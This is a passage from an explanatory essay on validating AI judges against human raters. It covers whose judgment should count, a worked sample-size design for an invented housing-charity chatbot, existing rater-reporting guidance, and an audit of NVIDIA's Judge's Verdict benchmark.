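That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new juries, because the jury model and the standard classifier also predict differently. Measuring the effect of composition alone would require using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matches the original pool's composition. A changed verdict also doesn't show that the new one is better. The jurors never saw the comments, so a verdict is only a prediction of what such people would say. A team that validated an AI judge against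 these verdicts would partly be measuring agreement between two models.

The moderators were an unusual group, all under 35 and only four of them women. Jury Learning makes the choice of jury visible, but someone still needs the authority to make that choice.

### Who should have the final say

The case for experts is strongest when the question is factual, such as whether a dose is dangerous. But knowing the facts does not give experts authority over other people's values. A doctor can estimate a treatment's risks, but the patient has to decide whether the benefits are worth them. Experts also disagree about matters that seem factual. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of misinformation in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages.

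People directly affected by a decision live with its consequences and may notice what others miss. Gordon and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ people, who may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general population. Most of the moderators in their study seemed to accept this reasoning, since they added seats for groups that the sample comments targeted. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected, and that choice can determine the outcome of a vote. Removing a comment affects its author as well as its target, and people within either group may disagree.

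A representative sample of the public has a better claim to legitimacy when a chatbot serves everyone, because no interested party decides which views prevail. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 by asking about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting list shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own rules and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable.

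This is good evidence that ordinary people can produce workable rules. It is weaker evidence about cases that divide a society, because the organizers kept proposals that had support across different groups of voters and left out the most divisive ones. Two people can endorse a rule that a chatbot should be impartial and still disagree about whether a particular answer is impartial. Majority rule can also override a small group that has much more at stake, and a sample of Americans has no obvious authority over users in other countries.

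The alternative is to have raters follow the developer's written policy. They then have to agree only on what the policy requires, not on values, so their disagreements are easier to resolve. If the policy is published, users and critics can object to particular passages, which they can't do when the standard is the unwritten opinions of anonymous raters. The main objection is that the developer sets the standard for its own product. A judge can apply a bad policy perfectly, and even a good policy will have gaps like the one that divided the Thai examiners.

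Public input can make a written policy less one-sided. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to value-laden questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the policy. Where they did not, OpenAI made the final decision, revising some passages and rejecting or postponing other changes.

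## What a validation dataset should contain and report

Once a team has decided whose judgment should count, it can design the dataset around that decision. In an invented example, a housing charity runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and eviction. Three users score each answer for clarity from 1 to 5, and staff rewrite the answers that score badly. The charity wants an AI judge to take over the scoring.

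### Stating the claim and choosing the raters

Before collecting any ratings, the team writes down the claim it hopes to make, that the judge's clarity scores are at least as close to the average opinion of the charity's users as the mean of three users' scores is. The claim specifies the construct (clarity), the target population (the users) and the standard the judge has to meet.

The claim does not cover legal accuracy, which most tenants can't assess. To use the judge for that too, the charity needs a separate validation with housing lawyers as raters. Even closely related qualities can need separate checks. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

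Two thirds of the charity's users are native English speakers, and the rest learned English later. The team suspects the two groups differ in which answers they find clear, so it recruits from both. Since the charity has a list of its users, the team can invite people at random from each group. Some will decline, so the team compares those who accept with everyone on the list, using recorded details such as age. Without a list, the team would have to recruit by quota, which doesn't correct for differences that aren't recorded.

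### Running the pilot

Twelve people from each group score the same 40 answers, which makes 960 ratings. Because every rater scores every answer, the team can separate strictness from other disagreement:

| Source of variation within a group | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between answers | 0.50 |
| Raters' strictness | 0.20 |
| Other disagreement and noise | 0.70 |

One user's score therefore has a variance of 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 around the group's average opinion, and the mean of three users' scores has a variance of 0.30. Because the charity already relies on three users, the team requires the judge's average squared error to be below 0.30 to pass.

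In the pilot, the two groups' average scores for the same answer also typically differ by 0.6 points. A judge that perfectly reproduced the native speakers' opinion would have a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36 for the other group, which is too high. Measured against the average opinion of all users, the same judge would be off by only a third of 0.6, or 0.2 points, so its squared error would be 0.04 and it would pass easily. The team therefore requires the judge to pass in each group separately.

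### Setting the number of raters and answers

The team can't observe the judge's error directly, because the labels contain errors of their own. With n raters from a group,

average squared gap between judge and label = judge's squared error + σ²/n

where σ² is the error variance of one rating. The pilot estimate of σ² is 0.90, but with only 24 raters it could easily be too low. The team plans with 1.08, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

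Suppose a judge worth using would have a squared error of 0.20. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the number of answers needed to show that this is below 0.30 is

N = 2 × 2.93² × ((0.20 + σ²/n) / (0.30 − 0.20))²

The factor 2.93 gives a judge exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing and a judge with an error of 0.20 a 90% chance. The formula gives these approximate designs:

| Raters per answer from each group | Answers | Total ratings from both groups |
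|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 540 | 3,240 |
| 5 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 165 | 3,300 |

Five raters from each group is the cheapest of these designs. If each person scores 25 answers, the team needs 60 people per group.

With five raters, each group's label has a reliability of about 0.74 (0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90/5)), just below *PainterBench*'s threshold of 0.75. That is enough here because the team subtracts the label noise when it estimates the judge's error. If staff wanted to use the labels to decide which answers to rewrite, they might need more raters per answer.

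### Testing the judge and publishing the ratings

The team uses the 40 pilot answers to refine the judge's prompt and keeps them out of the final test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice for the models being tested. It calls tuning prompts on the data used for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The team also records the pass mark, judge model, prompt and planned analysis before it sees any of the judge's scores on the 300 test answers.

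Suppose the average squared gap is 0.41 for native speakers and 0.52 for people who learned English later, and the error variance of one rating is again 0.90. Subtracting 0.90/5 = 0.18 leaves errors of 0.23 and 0.34. The upper confidence limit for native speakers is about 0.29, so the judge passes for that group, but it fails for the later learners. The charity could let the judge replace native speakers on its panels and keep asking the later learners.

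The published dataset should have one row per rating, with the answer being rated, the score, the date, the version of the instructions, the rater's group and a random code that identifies each rater. If the file had contained only 300 average scores, readers could not have seen that the judge failed in one group. With the individual ratings, other researchers can also reweight the groups for a different population or check whether a few strict raters gave many of the low scores. The team should also publish the judge's scores, with its model version, prompt and settings.

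### Existing guidance on raters

None of the main guidance on human ratings legally binds a team that validates an AI judge, and the most detailed advice predates these judges. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations last revised in 2014, test developers whose validations rely on expert raters should describe how they chose the experts, what qualifications and training the experts had, whether the experts worked independently and how well the experts agreed.

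Health researchers who follow the 15-item Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, should specify the population of raters, explain how they sampled raters and chose their number, and report the uncertainty of the results. *CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a set of questions for people who build crowdsourced datasets. It covers which perspectives the task needs, who the raters were, how much they earned and how their individual answers became the final labels.

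Guidance for AI judges is thinner. The checklist by Yang and colleagues tells researchers to validate a judge on each criterion and to keep human experts for sensitive criteria and those on which the judge does poorly. It does not specify how many raters to use or who they should be. If a public dataset already covers the criterion, the checklist allows researchers to report the judge's correlation with that dataset's labels. This saves money, but they then rely on raters someone else chose for another purpose.

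Calderon and colleagues ask for a description of the raters and their agreement. They recommend experts where possible and accept the researchers themselves as raters if they have experience with the task. That advice could give the charity the wrong raters, because an experienced housing adviser may find something clear that a tenant does not.

| Guidance | What it covers about raters | Status |
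|---|---|---|
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | Selection, qualifications, training, independence, agreement | Established professional standard, which courts and regulators have cited in matters of testing |
| GRRAS | Population, sampling, number, independence, agreement | Established reporting guideline in health research |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Perspectives, demographics, pay, use of individual answers | Research proposal |
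| Calderon and colleagues | Profile, expertise, training, agreement | Research recommendation |
| Yang and colleagues | A human check for each criterion, experts for sensitive ones | Research recommendation |

None of the five gives a rule for choosing the number of raters based on the decision the judge will make, though GRRAS asks researchers to explain the number they chose. None of them requires researchers to report the judge's agreement with each group of raters separately.

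Governments have started to publish general guidance on AI evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate judges "against human judgements on a representative sample". This most naturally means a sample of outputs, so a team could follow the advice by drawing 200 outputs at random and having one colleague rate them all.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly issued drafts for voluntary use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on the guide AI 800-2, and the international network still cited the draft in July. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing custom assessments. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation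 standards* (2026) reports on draft templates for documenting datasets and models. These templates would be a natural place to record who the raters were.

In NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) split the variation in benchmark results into its sources. They analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks that have answer keys and so involve no raters, but the same kind of statistical model can separate variation due to raters from variation due to items.

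The European Union comes closest to having a binding rule. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models there are legally required to evaluate them, and can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but these requirements don't determine whose ratings an AI judge should match.

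New reporting formats may also have little effect if nobody fills them in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a format that covers an evaluation from design to publication, with every field optional. The paper's platform covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it gathers most of its information automatically, so these figures do not show that developers have adopted the format. For the median benchmark, public sources supplied only 10.7% of the documentation the platform looks for. An optional field about raters would probably stay empty too.

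### An audit of *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in October 2025, documents its raters better than many validations do. Its 1,994 items come from six question-answering datasets, including ones on reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. Three people compared each chatbot answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then had 54 AI judges make the same comparison.

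Deciding whether an answer matches a reference takes careful reading and some knowledge of the subject. The raters were well suited to this task because they had degrees, relevant expertise and experience with this kind of rating. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the mean of three raters.

But these figures come from a carefully filtered pool of raters. NVIDIA chose native-level English speakers based in North America, trained them with model examples, and kept only those who reached 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. It used the pilot to screen and train raters, not to decide how many the study needed. Like other qualification tests, the pilot may have excluded careful people, in this case those who interpreted partial credit differently from NVIDIA. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect North American perspectives.

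The paper gives the number of raters per item but not the total, so the same three people may have scored everything, or dozens may have taken turns. The total affects the threshold for passing. The researchers counted a judge as "human-like" if its agreement with people was within one standard deviation of the human average, and they calculated that standard deviation from only three human κ values, one for each pair of raters. If many people took turns in each of the three positions, their differences would partly cancel out and the standard deviation would shrink, making the test stricter for reasons unrelated to the judge.

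The pass mark has other problems. A judge first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the mean of the three raters, and 36 judges did. If we treat alpha as a correlation, a fourth rater of the same kind would reach about 0.85, a level only 13 judges reached. Of those 36 judges, 27 then qualified as "human-like" or better, but 18 would have qualified with a cutoff of half a standard deviation and 33 with a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations.

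The published z-scores are also hard to reproduce. Six judges have positive z-scores, which should mean that they agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, yet their κ values are below the human average of 0.801. According to the paper, the human average changes with the judge in the group, but the formula uses only pairs of humans, so the judge cannot affect it. Readers would have to check the published code to find out which calculation produced the scores.

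The four models that wrote the answers also served as judges, so they could have favoured their own writing. One of them, Mixtral 8x22B, had the highest κ of the 54 judges, at 0.813. The reference answers leave less room for this bias, but the overall scores can't rule it out. NVIDIA released only 600 of the 5,982 ratings, covering 200 items, so other researchers can't check the rest.

At most, this design supports the claim that five of the judges agreed with trained, college-educated North American raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another when scoring four models' answers to English questions against a reference. The narrow rater pool probably does little harm to that claim, because most careful readers would agree on whether an answer matches a reference. The results do not show that the same judges can score answers without a reference, predict whether users will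 be satisfied, or work in other languages. The researchers list medical, legal and multilingual data as future work.

### Costs and objections

The charity's study is fairly cheap, though expense is the obvious objection to all this. Its pilot and main study take 3,960 ratings, or 66 hours at a minute each. At $15 an hour, that costs about $990 plus recruitment. But having three lawyers check the accuracy of the same 300 answers would cost $22,500, at ten minutes per check and $150 an hour.

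A team that can't afford this should narrow its claim rather than hire cheaper raters to support the same one. With one lawyer and 100 answers, it could report how often the AI judge agrees with that lawyer on the topics those answers cover. It could also pay lawyers to list the points each answer must contain, as physicians did for HealthBench, and hire cheaper raters to check the AI judge against the list.

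Collecting raters' demographics also creates a privacy risk, which grows when the dataset has persistent rater codes. Three age groups, two genders, four ethnic groups and three levels of education make 72 combinations. With 120 raters, each combination has fewer than two people on average, so a colleague who knew that someone had taken part could often identify that person's ratings. Some ratings may reveal political or religious views.

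The charity needs to publish only each rater's language group, because its claim depends on no other trait. Teams that need more detail can publish broad categories and give researchers the full records under an agreement not to identify anyone. Merging small groups into broad categories can hide a judge's failure in those groups, but a team can reduce this problem by analysing the detailed records itself and publishing the variance between groups. Raters should be able to decline any demographic question.

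A fixed threshold, such as a κ of 0.8 for every judge, would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. Teams could also reach it by choosing lopsided comparisons or screening out raters who disagree, though it would be easier to enforce than a separate pass mark for each study. Calderon and colleagues accept any tolerance that researchers can justify. They suggest considering the consequences of a mistake and setting stricter thresholds where the stakes are high.

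Teams that set their own pass marks can also game the validation by choosing easy ones. The charity could have compared its judge with one user instead of three, which would have raised the limit from 0.30 to 0.90. Publishing the pass mark in advance prevents the team from adjusting it to fit the result, but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. To apply their own standard, readers also need the individual ratings.

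Many uses of a judge don't need a study of this size. If a developer is choosing between two drafts of a prompt and will notice a bad choice the next day, rating 50 outputs personally may be enough. But if a judge is used to decide which medical answers reach patients without review, even the charity's design would be too small to measure rare, dangerous mistakes. A team can start with a small check and collect more ratings when it uses the judge for more important decisions. The risk is that people will cite the original check as if it covered the new use.
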